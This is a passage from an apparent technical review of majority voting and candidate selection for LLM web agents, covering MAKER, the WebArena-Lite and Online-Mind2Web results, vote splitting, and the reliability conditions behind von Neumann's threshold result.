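On WebArena-Lite, the first few votes helped, but going from 10 to 20 candidates doubled the computation without improving results. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in candidates lowered the number of completed tasks, from about 68 with one candidate to about 45 with 20. Chance would not easily produce a drop that large, although the result comes from a single run of the test.

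Lee and colleagues think the votes probably split among actions that differ in wording but do the same thing. Suppose a model proposes a good action 60% of the time, in three equally common wordings, and a bad action 40% of the time, always in the same wording. A single sample is right 60% of the time, but each good wording gets only about 20% of the votes, so with enough votes the bad action almost always wins. In MAKER's hardest step, the votes split among wrong answers, which helped the correct answer win.

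They did not measure vote splitting on Online-Mind2Web, but a third test suggests that splitting explains only part of the decline. On GoBrowse, a set of 341 easier tasks, they compared votes with and without a language model that merges equivalent actions. With eight candidates, merging raised the success rate from 83.3% to 84.5%. With 16, the rate rose only from 81.8% to 82.1%, still below the 83.3% for a single candidate. The votes in the table above also used merging, so any harmful splitting in them came from equivalent actions that the merging step missed. The model's most common action may also be wrong at some important steps, as in Checkers Jumping.

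Asking the model to choose among the candidates worked better than counting votes. With five candidates on Online-Mind2Web, one extra call to make this choice raised the success rate from 20.2% to 27.4%. But the model sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote, and it succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks where this happened, compared with 46.9% of the others. The gap may exist because harder or longer tasks give the model more chances to overrule the vote.

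Lee and colleagues therefore made the extra call only when the votes were divided. This raised success to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, and used slightly fewer tokens than always making the extra call. Both figures use the cut-off for "divided" that worked best on those same tasks. The average WebArena-Lite score across all the cut-offs they tried was 45.6%.

For agents that operate a screen, *Bel* (2026) instead marks each candidate action on its own copy of the screenshot and estimates the probability that the action is the right next step. This estimate is based on what is on the screen, while a vote only counts how often the model proposed the action.

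### What the threshold result requires of each step

On Towers of Hanoi, MAKER nearly meets the conditions of von Neumann's result. A program counts the votes without error, the samples for each step are independent, and the vote corrects mistakes before the next step begins. Because the count is exact, MAKER also doesn't need von Neumann's bundles and layers of gates.

MAKER keeps only the winning answer from each vote, so it can't recover from a wrong decision, and every vote has to be right. Von Neumann's machine carries many copies of each signal forward, which lets later gates outvote faulty copies.

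The right answer must therefore be more common than any wrong one at every step, and a low average error rate doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a task has a million very easy steps and one step on which 45% of samples are right and the other 55% give the same wrong answer. The hard step raises the average error rate by less than one in a million. Yet a system that requires a lead of three votes completes the task only 35% of the time, and one that requires a lead of ten completes it only 12% of the time.

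*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a similar design for business tasks, assumes the missing condition. It calculates the chance that two samples are both wrong as the square of the error rate, on the grounds that different random seeds make calls independent. As with questions on a benchmark, independence holds within a single step but not across steps of unequal difficulty. If a model errs on 0.1% of samples overall, and all its errors fall on 0.2% of the steps, two samples are both wrong 500 times as often as the assumption implies.

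In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) study a different kind of system, in which agents check overlapping parts of a task. They use the mathematics of error-correcting codes for messages with missing pieces. In their model, an agent or a check can fail to return a result, but any result it returns is correct. They derive a threshold for the rate of missing results, below which the network can fill in most of the gaps. The theory does not cover confidently wrong answers. MAKER's filter brings a system closer to these conditions by turning some wrong answers into missing ones, which the system can replace with new samples.

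Web navigation is even further from meeting the threshold conditions. Several outputs can be right at the same step, and a wrong action can change which pages the agent sees afterwards. Without an answer key for each step, the user also can't measure p or calculate how large a vote lead to require.

Hard steps are difficult to find in advance for the same reason. The system can detect a step on which the votes are nearly balanced, like number 10,241, because it takes many rounds, and can then reword the prompt or ask another model. But if 90% of samples make the same mistake, the first three votes are all wrong 73% of the time, so the vote usually ends as quickly as on an easy step and the number of rounds doesn't reveal the problem.
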